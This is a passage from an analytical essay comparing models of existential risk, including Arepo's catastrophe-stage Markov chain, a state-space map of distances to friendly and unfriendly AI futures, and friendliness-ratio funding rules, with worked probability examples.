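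Arepo considers "unrecoverable" superfluous. Ord expects any dystopia to end eventually, and to leave humanity more likely to die out than to fulfil its potential. If so, most of the loss comes from the early extinction that the dystopia leads to. Arepo also sees no natural line between recoverable and unrecoverable setbacks, because he thinks nearly any setback, including the 2008 financial crisis, makes humanity slightly less likely ever to settle the stars. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had turned to expected value for a similar reason.

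The thresholds for a global catastrophe are arbitrary too. By Arepo's figures, Covid-19 probably killed over 20 million people and cost over $10 trillion, yet he wasn't sure that people in the field treated it as a global catastrophe. A fixed sum also becomes a smaller share of the world economy as the economy grows. It had grown about 2.5-fold in 20 years, so a $10 trillion loss at the start of that period would have been 2.5 times as large in proportion. Bostrom and Ćirković could accept all this, since they said they didn't yet need a precise cut-off. Arepo's better point is that a category based on size encourages people to assume that bigger disasters do more harm to the distant future, which may be true but needs an argument.

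His complaint about suffering catastrophes applies mainly to an old definition. He imagines a universe of happy people who sometimes feel melancholy about their ancestors, which could contain more suffering than Earth ever has. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the main organisation working on these risks, has since changed its definition to require that the suffering be significant relative to expected future suffering. Lukas Gloor, formerly of the Center, explained in a comment on Aird's post that the older wording covered a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches.

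"Recovery" is the most troublesome term, because people attach probabilities to it. Arepo found writers using it for a return to industry, for a return to roughly today's technology, and for a space programme capable of settling other worlds. The same "90% chance of recovery" can therefore describe collapses with very different effects on humanity's prospects. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of settling the stars, and would have a 90% chance of rebuilding industry after a collapse. If the rebuilt civilisation had the same prospects as ours, the collapse would lower the chance of settling the stars to 45%, a loss of a tenth. If the rebuilt civilisation had only a 20% chance, the collapse would lower it to 18%, a loss of nearly two thirds.

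### The hierarchy

Arepo wanted terms that people could use in expected-value calculations, and he set four requirements for them:

- The key concepts should have well-defined formal relations to each other.
- Separate categories should mark differences in kind, like that between plants and animals, and not differences of degree, like that between mountains and hills.
- The wording should be close to ordinary language.
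- The wording should be precise, and shouldn't suggest ideas that the definition leaves out.

He admits that the last two usually conflict. His own terms form a hierarchy:

- *Longtermist regress* is a noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future.
  - A *contraction* is an event that noticeably lowers the number of people we expect ever to live.
    - A *milestone contraction* sends civilisation back past some achievement that seems essential on the way to astronomical numbers of people.
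    - A *sub-milestone contraction* sets civilisation back without crossing such a point.
  - An *average wellbeing decrease* is an event that noticeably lowers wellbeing per person.

Each term has a positive counterpart, such as progress or expansion. Premature extinction, the extreme case of a contraction, is the end of humanity's sentient descendants long before the heat death of the universe. A milestone doesn't have to be good in itself. Arepo counts the development of weapons that could wreck civilisation as one, because he thinks nobody could settle another planet without first becoming able to do great damage to this one.

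The hierarchy only partly meets his requirements. "Noteworthy" and "noticeably" are still vague, but only about the size of a quantity, so two people who disagree can each state a figure. The names are also far from ordinary language. For example, the hierarchy uses "preindustrial technological milestone contraction" for what the philosopher William MacAskill calls a civilisational catastrophe, in which society loses the ability to make most industrial technology.

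### The counterexample

In the original version, every longtermist regress was either a contraction or an average wellbeing decrease. This seems to follow if total value is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, since the total could then fall only if one of the two fell.

A commenter showed how. Future A is certain and has a population of 3 and an average wellbeing of 3, in arbitrary units, so its value is 9. Future B depends on a coin toss. Heads gives a population of 7 with an average wellbeing of 1, and tails gives a population of 1 with an average wellbeing of 7. The value of B is 7 either way, so an event that replaces A with B makes the future worse and is a longtermist regress. But expected population and expected average wellbeing both rise from 3 to 4, so the same event is also an expansion and an average wellbeing increase.

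The mistake was to multiply the two averages, which would make B worth 16. For a population N and a wellbeing W, the correct formula is

E[N × W] = E[N] × E[W] + Cov(N, W),

where E again stands for expected value and the covariance, Cov(N, W), measures how far the two quantities vary together. It is zero if they are independent. In B, a large population always comes with low wellbeing, so the covariance is −9 and the value is 16 − 9 = 7.

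Arepo accepted the point and revised the post, demoting contraction and average wellbeing decrease from core concepts to heuristics. He still thought each useful if one holds the other quantity fixed, or expects population and average wellbeing to be positively correlated. But positive correlation isn't enough. A coin toss between a population of 5 with a wellbeing of 5 and a population of 1 with a wellbeing of 1 is worth 13 on average. Replacing it with future A lowers the value to 9, while average population and average wellbeing both stay at 3. For the original claim to be safe, the event must not lower their covariance.

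He also concluded that expected value can't be cleanly divided into simple factors without strong assumptions. One way to save the hierarchy is to define average wellbeing as expected total value divided by expected population. In B this is 7/4, or 1.75, so average wellbeing falls from 3 to 1.75 and the regress is an average wellbeing decrease after all. But this definition gives more weight to futures with more people. If both sides of the coin had a population of 4, average wellbeing would be 4. Changing the populations to 7 and 1 would lower it to 1.75, although life in each future would be exactly as good. The definition therefore no longer separates how many people there are from how well they live, and separating them was Arepo's reason for having two terms.

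The commenter could find the error because a single counterexample would refute the claim that a regress is "either a contraction or an average wellbeing decrease", and anyone could look for one. Two partly overlapping circles rule out almost nothing, since they allow events that belong to both categories or to only one. Readers can still question some of the claims in the diagrams. One asked Aird why a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering counted as failed continuation. Aird replied that a future with astronomical suffering is probably not close to the best possible one, and admitted that his wording had been imprecise. That answer is reasonable but rests on a moral judgment, whereas the dispute about futures A and B ended as soon as both sides had done the sum.

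### Stages after a catastrophe

The hierarchy was preparation for a model of what happens after a collapse. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next stage depends only on the present stage. The version that Arepo published in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (2023) has seven stages:

- extinction, which includes every future in which our descendants fail to leave the Earth before the Sun dies;
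- preindustrial;
- industrial, but without weapons that could bring down civilisation;
- current perils, the period since 1945, in which humanity has had such weapons but no independent settlements elsewhere;
- future perils, the same dangerous stage for a civilisation that has already had a serious setback;
- multiplanetary, with at least two isolated settlements that could each carry on alone;
- interstellar, with self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, or some other form of existential security.

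Extinction and interstellar are absorbing states. From either time of perils, civilisation can fall back to an earlier stage, possibly many times. An earlier version also had a stage in which survivors struggle to stay alive, but Arepo removed it after Luisa Rodriguez's research persuaded him that humanity would almost certainly get through it. He separated current from future perils because a later civilisation would have to survive its own nuclear near misses from the beginning, with hardly any fossil fuels, though it would have at least one collapse to learn from.

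Arepo didn't assign probabilities to these transitions. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, another post in his series, offers calculators where people can enter their own. A simplified example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. It leaves out the industrial and multiplanetary stages.

| From | To interstellar | To extinction | To preindustrial | To future perils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
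| Current perils | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Future perils | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |

Let s be the chance that a preindustrial world eventually reaches the stars. It has to get back to a time of perils, and then either succeed or collapse and start again, so

s = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.6s),

which gives s ≈ 0.59. Our own chance is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.59, or about 73%. A collapse today would lower it from 73% to 59%, so it would do a fifth as much damage as extinction. Someone who looked only at the 90% chance of regaining modern technology would put the damage at a tenth.

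This is the simplest version, in which every new civilisation has the same prospects. Arepo also describes a version in which prospects worsen with each collapse. If resources allowed only one more attempt, the chance would be about 61% now and 27% after a collapse, so a collapse would do more than half as much damage as extinction.

A third version counts individual years of progress through the time of perils to include smaller setbacks. Arepo gives a toy example of an economic depression that delays progress by ten years. If the annual risk of a milestone contraction is 0.2%, the delay adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If such a contraction lowers the chance of success by a fifth, the depression reduces the future's expected value by about 0.4%. This loss is small compared with extinction, but depressions are much more likely.

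Some of the earlier vagueness remains at the boundaries between stages. Arepo wonders whether a good enough system of bunkers, or even New Zealand, could count as a self-sustaining settlement. The model also has no separate stage for a global dictatorship, and can represent one only as a change, for better or worse, in the average transition probabilities.

### Depleted resources

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that prospects worsen with each collapse because every civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. It burns fossil fuels, and it scatters copper and phosphorus so widely that its successors need far more energy to collect them. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that scrap from our civilisation might help the next one. Arepo thinks it would help only a little, since much of the metal would corrode within about 500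 years.

He also defines "recovery". A civilisation has recovered when it regains technology "up to but not beyond" the level at which it can cause its own collapse, so recovery takes humanity only to the start of the next time of perils. The chance of eventual success is then the chance of recovering multiplied by the chance of succeeding after recovery. Arepo says that almost all the literature is about the chance of recovering.

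If r is the annual risk of collapse and N is the number of years needed to get through the time of perils, the chance of getting through is (1 − r)^N. Arepo assumes that each collapse multiplies N by a constant factor f, which he calls friction. The chance for the kth civilisation is then

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1)).

The table gives his results for a time of perils that lasts 120 years without friction. Our own civilisation has already survived 80 of those years.

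| Annual risk of collapse | Our civilisation | The next, friction 1.4 | The next, friction 4 | The next, friction 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 87% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |

Going by the first row, a collapse would do between an eighth and five sixths as much damage as extinction, depending on friction. Arepo says friction is extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude. The other inputs are rough too. He got the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to build a colony on Mars, a method he acknowledges is not rigorous.

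These percentages also leave out any civilisation after the next one. This hardly matters with a friction of 16, because a third civilisation would have almost no chance of success. But with a friction of 1.4 and an annual risk of 0.1%, a third would have a 79% chance and a fourth 71%. If humanity then recovered after every collapse, some civilisation would almost certainly succeed, and a collapse today would do well under 1% as much damage as extinction. So Arepo's conclusion that we should worry about collapse almost as urgently as extinction holds only if friction is high, annual risk is high or there is a serious chance of never recovering. Michael Dickens made a similar objection in the comments. He said the conclusion depends on the numbers and doubted they would support it.

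Dickens also criticised the parable that gives the post its title, in which a civilisation lives on apples from a very tall tree and has to keep building longer ladders. If the civilisation collapses, it has to start again with short ladders and bare lower branches. Dickens pointed out that this makes the ladders hard to rebuild, but leaves people no worse off than before once they have rebuilt them. The parable is therefore about recovery, while Arepo's argument was about what happens after recovery. Arepo agreed with this criticism.

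The formula also reveals an error in Arepo's captions. They say that with a friction of 1.4, the fourth civilisation would take 4 times as long as the first and the fifth 16 times as long. A constant factor of 1.4 reaches 4 only at the fifth civilisation and 16 at the ninth. With an annual risk of 0.1%, the fifth civilisation's chance should be 62%, not 15%.

### The utilitarian sum

One commenter objected that the hierarchy assumes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, although people with many other moral views also care about the distant future. Arepo replied that "wellbeing" can cover far more than utilitarians usually mean by it, and that anyone could replace it with "value" if they preferred. He would have done so himself, but "average value decrease" sounded as if it were about people's values getting worse.

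This reply addresses what makes a life good, but not the multiplication. Multiplying the number of people by an average gives a sum over people, whatever the average measures. Someone who cares about how equally wellbeing is spread, or who sees no value in creating extra people, can't express that view by choosing a different word for wellbeing. They could still use the top term, longtermist regress, because it means only a fall in expected value and doesn't specify what has value. The objection therefore applies to the level below, which the counterexample also undermined.

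Even some people who add up wellbeing would reject the labels. If average wellbeing were negative, a contraction would be an improvement. Dickens adds that settling the stars could be much worse than staying on Earth if it spread the suffering of wild animals. Arepo accepts this is possible but doubts that people with so much control over their surroundings would take wild animals with them.

Arepo had objected that the term "existential catastrophe" covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the end. His own model is harsher, because it puts a billion comfortable years on Earth in the same state as extinction next week. The 2025 post defines flourishing as becoming an interstellar species for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. His defence is that an interstellar future would be so much larger than an earthbound one that the difference between extinction now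 and extinction in 600 million years hardly matters by comparison. This works for people who accept the calculation, but anyone else would have to split the extinction state in two and give each part its own value.

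## A map of distances to good and bad futures

Arepo's chain distinguishes kinds of civilisation, but in its simplest version every year in the time of perils is the same. A world on the brink of disaster and a world with centuries to spare would both be in "current perils". In a February 2020 forum post, *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories*, Shovelain and Kristoffersson had already suggested a way to tell such worlds apart. They argued that people who plan against existential risks use the key concepts informally, and so have trouble saying how close the world is to good and bad outcomes, how probable each outcome is, and what could change the world's course. They proposed a map on which a position is a set of distances from those outcomes.

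### How the map works

Each point on the map is a state of the world, and a trajectory is a path across the map. Each coordinate measures how far the world is from one stable future. Shovelain and Kristoffersson illustrate this with two futures, one shaped by "friendly" AI, which has values humans would favour, and one shaped by "unfriendly" AI, which doesn't. The x-coordinate is the distance from the unfriendly future and the y-coordinate is the distance from the friendly one. Both distances are positive today, and advancing technology will probably reduce at least one.

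When a coordinate drops below zero, the world enters the corresponding future and never leaves. Both futures are therefore absorbing states, like extinction and interstellar settlement in Arepo's chain. The bad future is an existential catastrophe. In the good one, society is wise and coordinated enough to guarantee its future against existential risks and other dystopian outcomes, perhaps with the help of friendly AI.

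The map has no time axis, so two worlds could follow the same line at different speeds, one in ten years and the other in a hundred. Shovelain and Kristoffersson expect speed to depend mainly on the rate of technological development. They also expect it to be uneven, because the world might move quickly along its trajectory after an important insight and then hardly move for years.

In the comments, adamShimi described the world's motion as an arrow. Research on hardware or distributed computing lengthens the arrow, so the world moves further in the same direction in the same time, while AI safety research changes the direction. Kristoffersson replied that this was the intuition he wanted the map to convey. But whether general technology affects only the arrow's length is an empirical question. If Yudkowsky is right that unsafe systems gain more from extra computing power than safe ones do,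 faster chips also turn the arrow towards unfriendly AI.

### Two researchers and one programme

Shovelain and Kristoffersson say the map is mainly useful for helping researchers find where they disagree. They imagine two researchers considering an intervention, such as funding a programme of AI safety research. Both expect the programme to bend the world's trajectory in the same way. But one thinks unfriendly AI will be much easier to build, and so places the world closer to it. From that starting point, the world reaches unfriendly AI before the programme can make much difference. The researchers therefore disagree about whether the programme is enough because they place the world at different points on the map.

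The post gives no figures, but invented ones show how much the starting point can matter. Suppose both researchers put friendly AI 20 units away and think the world is moving one unit a year towards each future. The programme has no effect for eight years, then slows the approach of unfriendly AI to a quarter of a unit a year.

- The pessimist puts unfriendly AI 6 units away. It arrives in year 6, two years before the programme starts to work.
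- The optimist puts it 12 units away. When the programme starts to work, 4 units remain, which will last 16 years at the slower pace. Friendly AI is then 12 years away, so it arrives first. Without the programme, unfriendly AI would have arrived eight years ahead of it.

With these figures, the programme is enough if unfriendly AI is more than 11 units away. Two researchers who put the distance at 6 and 10 units should both conclude that the programme is too slow, and two who put it at 12 and 18 should both want to fund it. Their disagreement affects the decision only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of 11.

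Real researchers will often disagree about the direction of travel and the programme's effects as well as the starting point. The map can't show which of them is right, but to use it, each has to state a position on all three.

### A version with three states

Nobody knows the world's exact position or where it is heading, so Shovelain and Kristoffersson represent a trajectory as a probability distribution that changes over time. The first distribution covers the positions the world might be in now. A *transition matrix*, a table of chances like the one for Arepo's chain, turns each year's distribution into the next year's. The result resembles a random walk that drifts in some direction, and more of the probability ends up in the absorbing states as time passes.

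They don't supply a matrix, so the one below is an illustration with invented figures. It reduces the whole map to three states, with "unsettled" covering every position from which both futures are still possible.

| From | To unsettled | To catastrophe | To lasting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Lasting safety | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A world that starts out unsettled has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of safety after one year. After ten years the chances are about 9% and 18%. After a hundred years they are 32% and 63%, and the chance that the world is still unsettled is less than 5%.

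Let c be the chance that catastrophe comes first. Either it happens this year, or the world remains unsettled and faces the same chance again, so

c = 0.01 + 0.97c,

which gives c = 0.01/0.03, or 1/3. Only the ratio of the two annual chances matters here. The expected wait until one of the futures arrives is 1/0.03, or about 33 years, and this depends on their sum. The next table shows what happens if somebody changes one or both of the annual chances.

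| Change | Annual chance of catastrophe | Annual chance of safety | Catastrophe comes first | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 1/3 | 33 years |
| Halve the danger | 0.5% | 2% | 1/5 | 40 years |
| Double progress towards safety | 1% | 4% | 1/5 | 20 years |
| Halve both | 0.5% | 1% | 1/3 | 67 years |

Halving the danger reduces the chance of catastrophe as much as doubling the rate of progress towards safety, but it leaves the world unsettled for twice as long. Halving both the danger and the rate of progress doubles the wait without changing the chance of catastrophe.

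### Does slowing down lower the risk?

In this model, slowing everything down equally lowers the risk over any fixed period but not the eventual risk. Halving both annual chances, for example, cuts the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years from 20% to 12%. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably count this as a success, but for someone who cares about the whole future, the slowdown only delays the outcome and leaves the eventual risk the same.

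A slowdown lowers the eventual risk if it reduces the annual chance of catastrophe by a larger proportion than the annual chance of safety, and raises it if the proportion is smaller. For example, if it halves the chance of catastrophe and cuts the chance of safety by a quarter, catastrophe comes first with probability 1/4. If the two reductions are swapped, the probability is 3/7, or about 43%. So anyone who claims that slowing down lowers existential risk needs a reason to think that danger would slow more than safety. One possible reason is that safety research can continue while the building of powerful systems pauses. However, safety researchers may need powerful systems to study.

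A slowdown might not affect every source of danger, though all this assumes that it does. Some danger comes from the state the world is in, and some comes from the transition to a new state, as with Bostrom's urn. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in a forum wiki, calls these *state risks* and *step risks*. Asteroids are a state risk, and AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

State risks make a general slowdown worse. Suppose that asteroids and other dangers unrelated to new technology add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of catastrophe, and that a slowdown halves the original 1% and 2% but doesn't change this addition. The slowdown then raises the chance that catastrophe comes first from 35% to 38%. If the addition is 0.5 points, the slowdown raises that chance from 43% to 50%.

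The wiki entry argues that most existential risk comes from steps, because most of it is man-made and man-made risks tend to be step risks. If so, these additions should be small. But at least one important man-made risk, nuclear war, instead accumulates for as long as countries keep large arsenals. Anyone who thinks nuclear war is a large part of total existential risk has a reason to worry about long delays that wouldn't apply if AI were the only danger.

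### Uncertainty about the rates

The three-state version treats the annual chances as known. If they are uncertain, using their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, while the annual chance of safety is still 2%. The average annual chance of catastrophe is 1%, as before. But if the true figure is 0, safety is certain to come first, and if it is 2%, either future is equally likely to. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 25%, not the 33% that the matrix gives.

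The matrix is wrong because it uses the same probabilities for every unsettled year, even though each year without a catastrophe would be evidence that the danger was never there. We can fix this by splitting "unsettled" into two states, one for each possible rate, with an even chance of starting in either. This is an example of the kind of probability distribution that Shovelain and Kristoffersson ask for, over the world's position and over the shape and speed of its trajectory.

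They add that a model should ideally not treat shape and speed as independent. They don't give an example, but a race between rival laboratories would be one. If competition makes the laboratories both faster and less careful, then rapid movement is evidence that the world is moving in a bad direction. In that case, slowing the race would improve the odds of a good future as well as delay the outcome.

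### Choosing a unit of distance

Shovelain and Kristoffersson say that the definition of distance is central to the map's meaning, but they don't choose one. Their candidates include hours of work, bits of information, computing time, actual time and "probabilistic distance", and the choice among them can change which future looks closer.

Suppose that unfriendly AI would take another 1,000 researcher-years of work and friendly AI another 2,000. Unfriendly AI is then half as far away as friendly AI, measured by work. But if 50 people are working on unfriendly AI and 200 on friendly AI, unfriendly AI is 20 years away and friendly AI only 10. A funder who looked only at the map of work would think the world was in trouble, even though the map of time shows it on course for safety.

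Distance could be measured in years, since what matters in the end is which future arrives first, but the map would then no longer separate speed from shape, which was one of its attractions. Every year, the world would move one year closer to each future. A funder who doubled the speed of research would appear to have moved the world to a new position, with both distances halved.

Probabilistic distance has a different drawback. If the world counts as close to catastrophe because catastrophe is likely, placing it on the map requires a forecast of its whole trajectory. The map would display that forecast well but wouldn't help anyone make it.

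Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest using several measures together. This should work well when the measures agree. When they disagree, as work and time do in the example, the funder has to know why. Here they disagree because four times as many people are working on friendly AI, and the funder should then ask whether that will last.

### Can the world move along one axis?

Shovelain and Kristoffersson describe a society that stops developing general AI capabilities and works only on friendly AI. They say its path could be a straight line towards the friendly future, "assuming it's possible to decouple progress on the two axes". Readers had disputed this key assumption five years earlier, in response to a simpler model that Shovelain had built with Ozzie Gooen.

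In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain describe two thresholds. Once the world has done enough general AI research, someone can build an artificial general intelligence, a system that can perform every intellectual task a human can. Once it has done enough friendliness research, someone can build a friendly one. They assume that whichever threshold the world reaches first decides the outcome. One commenter couldn't see how anyone would understand friendly AI without first understanding general AI. Another, jessicat, thought that friendliness research might consist of turning the problem of friendly AI into an ordinary AI problem, which would then require general AI research to solve.

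Gooen and Shovelain's model can accommodate this objection by counting the general research that a friendly system needs as part of the distance to friendly AI. But then the same research reduces both distances. If a friendly system needs everything that an unfriendly one needs and something more, the world can't reach the friendly threshold before the unfriendly one. Because the first threshold reached decides the outcome, humanity would then be doomed however carefully it steered.

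jessicat's own solution was for AI researchers to develop the necessary capabilities without publishing them and without running an unfriendly system in the meantime. This gives up the rule about thresholds. People can know how to build a dangerous system without building it, so running out of distance, when distance means missing knowledge, doesn't have to mean catastrophe. One of the replies to jessicat doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for more than about 20 years. Whether or not that is right, a map that allowed for it would need to separate what people know how to build from what they have actually built.

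In 2023, a reader named nathanhb made a related objection to the 2020 post. He pictured the way to safe AI as a narrow, winding ridge with deadly drops on both sides, and thought that every route included a long stretch close to danger. Choosing research that favours safety would then be irrelevant, and the task would be to get along the ridge without anyone taking a reckless shortcut. The map can show such a path as a line that runs close to the unfriendly axis for a long way. But small random movements matter more there than the average direction, so a single line would be misleading and the map would need to show the probability distribution.

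### A funding rule based on the two distances

Siebe Rozendal, who had commented on a draft, used the map to point out that a research project may not do good overall even if it advances the field more towards a good outcome than towards a bad one, because the bad outcome may be much closer. This contradicts a common-sense view about research. He proposed that a project's progress towards the good outcome, divided by its progress towards the bad one, should be at least as large as the distance to the good outcome divided by the distance to the bad one.

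In his example, friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10, so the rule requires a project to move the world 10 units towards friendly AI for every unit it moves towards unfriendly AI. A project that moves it 5 units towards friendly AI and 1 unit towards unfriendly AI fails, even though 5 is more than 1, because it covers 5% of the first distance and 10% of the second. A project that moves it 20 units and 1 unit passes, because it covers 20% and 10%. The rule compares shares of the remaining distances, so it works even if the two axes use different units.

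Gooen and Shovelain had proposed almost the same rule in 2015. They called the ratio of the distances the *friendliness ratio*. Its inverse, the *leakage ratio*, is the maximum amount of general AI research that a project may produce for each unit of friendliness research. With 2,000 units of friendliness research and 200 units of general research to go, the friendliness ratio is 10, so a project must produce at least 10 units of friendliness research for each unit of general research. Of their three hypothetical projects, a simulation of a rat failed with a ratio of 6, while a mathematics paper passed with 11 and some technical advocacy passed with 14.

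They also showed that passing isn't enough. Other people are doing general AI research too, and a group that wants friendly AI to come first has to make up for all of it. Let f be the friendliness ratio, l the group's leakage ratio and G the amount of general research that everyone else does each year. If nobody else does much friendliness research, the group needs to produce more than

f × G / (1 − f × l)

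units of it a year. With f = 10, a group that leaks nothing must produce 10 times as much research as the rest of the world's general AI researchers put together. At a leakage ratio of 0.05 it must produce 20 times as much. A group that did only work like the mathematics paper, with a leakage ratio of 1/11, would have to produce 110 times as much. Gooen and Shovelain found their own figures "a bit depressing", though they noted that the true distances might be more favourable.

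Rozendal's rule also depends on how uncertain the arrival times are. If the world moves one unit a year towards each future, his distances put unfriendly AI 10 years away and friendly AI 100 years away. The project that moves the world 5 units towards friendly AI and 1 unit towards unfriendly AI cuts these times to 9 and 95 years. Friendly AI would then arrive 86 years after unfriendly AI instead of 90, so the project helps by that measure.

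If these are only average waits and each future has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, as in the three-state model, the chance that unfriendly AI comes first is 100/110, or 90.9%, before the project and 95/104, or 91.3%, afterwards. By this measure the project does harm, as Rozendal's rule implies. The rule is right when the chance of success depends on the ratio of the two waits, which is reasonable if forecasts tend to be wrong by some factor, such as two or three. If they tend to be wrong by a fixed number of years, the gap between the waits is the better guide, and a project should be judged by the ratio of the two speeds rather than the two distances. Forecasts of distant technology seem more likely to be wrong by a factor, so Rozendal's rule is probably better.

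He also suggested refusing any project with a 1% or higher chance of moving the world 10 units towards unfriendly AI, enough to reach it in a single step. This condition doesn't limit the combined risk of many projects. A hundred independent projects, each with a 0.9% chance of disaster, would all pass, but together they would have about a 60% chance of causing one. The condition would also rule out a project with a 1% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of reaching friendly AI at once, even in a world that was otherwise 90% likely to end in catastrophe. A better rule would limit the total risk from all projects and weigh each project's risk against what it might achieve.

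Rozendal thought the real difficulty was enforcement, given the competition between China, the United States and the European Union. He added that researchers could still use the ratio to assess their own work, as long as they allowed for their tendency to be too optimistic about it.

### What the map leaves out

The map contains only two kinds of ending, and it treats all stably good futures as equally good and all catastrophes as equally bad. It therefore suits people who follow maxipok and only want to know how likely a stably good future is. It can't be used to judge whether the 20-year wait in the three-state version is better than the 40-year wait, because that requires a measure of value along the trajectory. The map shows an intervention as a bend in a line. Unlike models with explicit actions, it doesn't show who could bring the intervention about or what else they could do.

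The map also leaves out some states. A collapse that destroyed advanced technology would move the world away from both friendly and unfriendly AI, so on the two-axis map it would look partly like an improvement in safety. Shovelain and Kristoffersson allow for other versions of the map for other risks, and an extra axis for permanent collapse would help with this case, but nobody can add an axis for a danger they haven't thought of. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on the probability of AI doom, argues that any such estimate is affected by "option uncertainty" and "state-space uncertainty". Both also affect the map, and a probability distribution over its points doesn't remove either, since it covers only the points that somebody has included.

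The good future must also be perfectly safe. With a 0.01% annual chance of catastrophe, it would last 10,000 years on average, but the model would record only the catastrophe that eventually ended it.

### Calibration and later work

Shovelain and Kristoffersson admit that their model "won't do much good if it isn't calibrated or combined with more applied work". They suggest that researchers might estimate the distance to artificial general intelligence from the computing power it would need or from how quickly people are having relevant insights. They say this is hard because researchers can't sample worlds that have built such systems and don't fully know which designs are possible.

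The results of the three-state version depend heavily on its calibration. If the annual chance of safety is 2% and the annual chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0.2% to 5%, the chance that catastrophe comes first is anywhere from 9% to 71%. Experience would narrow the range of annual catastrophe rates only slowly, since thirty years without a catastrophe would be only about four times as likely at a rate of 0.2% as at 5%.

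Some conclusions hold whatever the annual chances of catastrophe and of reaching safety are. Halving both chances leaves the eventual risk unchanged, and halving the chance of catastrophe reduces the eventual risk as much as doubling the chance of reaching safety. So a general slowdown, which lowers both chances in the same proportion, doesn't reduce the eventual risk. These results don't show whether a particular slowdown would be general.

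The 2020 post ended with plans for versions of the map for particular risks, better measurements, a system for distributing resources and a software simulator. In the comments, Kristoffersson said that further work would also show uncertainty and speed on the graphs. Convergence later published related ideas, but these mostly took other approaches. Five months later, MichaelA and Shovelain (2020) drew a different map in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*. Its axes describe the people and institutions that influence the future, and its colours show how good the future is expected to be. They don't use distances to outcomes, but they keep the distinction between speed and direction, warning that giving power to well-meaning but misguided people may only speed them along a harmful path.

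Convergence Analysis also published causal diagrams that show how, for example, risky research could lead to a pandemic, then a collapse, then an existential catastrophe, and where people could intervene. These diagrams are more useful than the state-space map for identifying possible actions. But they weren't designed to produce numerical estimates, and the comparison with earlier work omits the map.

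*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), which Elliot Mckernon wrote from Shovelain's ideas, applies the trade-off behind the friendliness ratio to research that tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. Such research can make those systems more capable as well as safer. Mckernon recommends, for example, studying what an AI system values before studying how it plans, because knowledge about planning could more easily improve its planning. This is advice about direction, but the post doesn't calculate a ratio or estimate distances. One commenter rejected a claim quoted in the post, that any marginal slowdown in capabilities helps. He thought it depended on which capabilities slowed, since a system slightly better at explaining itself to humans might be safer. In terms of the map, he was saying that some progress in capabilities also moves the world towards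 the friendly future.

LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page lists 15 posts as most relevant, and none has a title that suggests a sequel to the map. Several are about AI regulation, and others cover forecasting and scenario planning. Arepo's chain may be the closest thing to a working version, since it also has absorbing states and a table of transitions. It replaces distances with stages, such as "preindustrial" and "multiplanetary", that an observer could recognise with less argument about units. However, it can't easily show the disagreement between two researchers who both think humanity is in the time of perils but differ on how near it is to the edge.

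## Adding choices: what can still be reached, and by which policy

Shovelain and Kristoffersson's map leaves out choices. To add them, a model has to list what people could do in each state and what would follow. Climate and sustainable development researchers have built such models, partly because their terms were also imprecise. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2017), in *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*, complain that scientists advise governments on "sustainability", "avoidability" and even "policy" without giving these terms a precise technical meaning.

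### Sorting states by what people can still do

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states without using probabilities or amounts of value. Their models need only three ingredients:

- a default path from each state, which the world follows if nobody intervenes;
- management options, which are other paths that people could switch to;
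- a division of all states into desirable and undesirable ones.

They picture humanity in a boat. The current is the default path, rowing is management, and the water is sunny where conditions are desirable and dark where they aren't. The important questions are whether the boat can reach sunny water and stay there, and how much rowing this takes.

| Region | What people can do from there |
|---|---|
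| Shelter | Stay in the sun forever without rowing |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun, though the boat would drift into the dark if they stopped |
| Lake | Either stay in the sun forever by rowing, or reach a shelter by going through the dark |
| Rest of the upstream | Reach a shelter, but not without spending time in the dark |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun forever by rowing, but never reach a shelter |
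| Rest of the downstream | Reach a backwater, but not without spending time in the dark |
| Eddy | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Perhaps enjoy the sun for a while, but end up in a trench whatever they do |
| Trench | Nothing that would ever bring them back into the sun |

A shelter counts as reachable here only if small disturbances along the way can't prevent arrival, which is slightly stricter than the usual meaning.

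Shelters, glades and lakes all belong to the upstream, which consists of every state from which people can reach a shelter. Once the boat has left the upstream it can never return, because any state with a way back would itself be upstream. This defines irrecoverable loss exactly, and the loss needn't be visible when it happens. In one of the paper's examples, a clean technology competes with a dirty one, and each gets cheaper as people produce more of it. A subsidy for the clean technology can overcome a small lead by the dirty one, but not a large lead. When the lead becomes too large, the world is in an abyss, even if people still use the dirty technology less than the agreed limit allows.

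### Two plants on a patch of land

Another example has two types of plant competing for the same land. Each type changes the soil to suit itself and harm the other, so a type that is well established tends to stay. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the land that the two types cover. Type 1 changes at the rate

dx₁/dt = x₁(√(x₁(1 − x₂)) − x₁) − h₁x₁,

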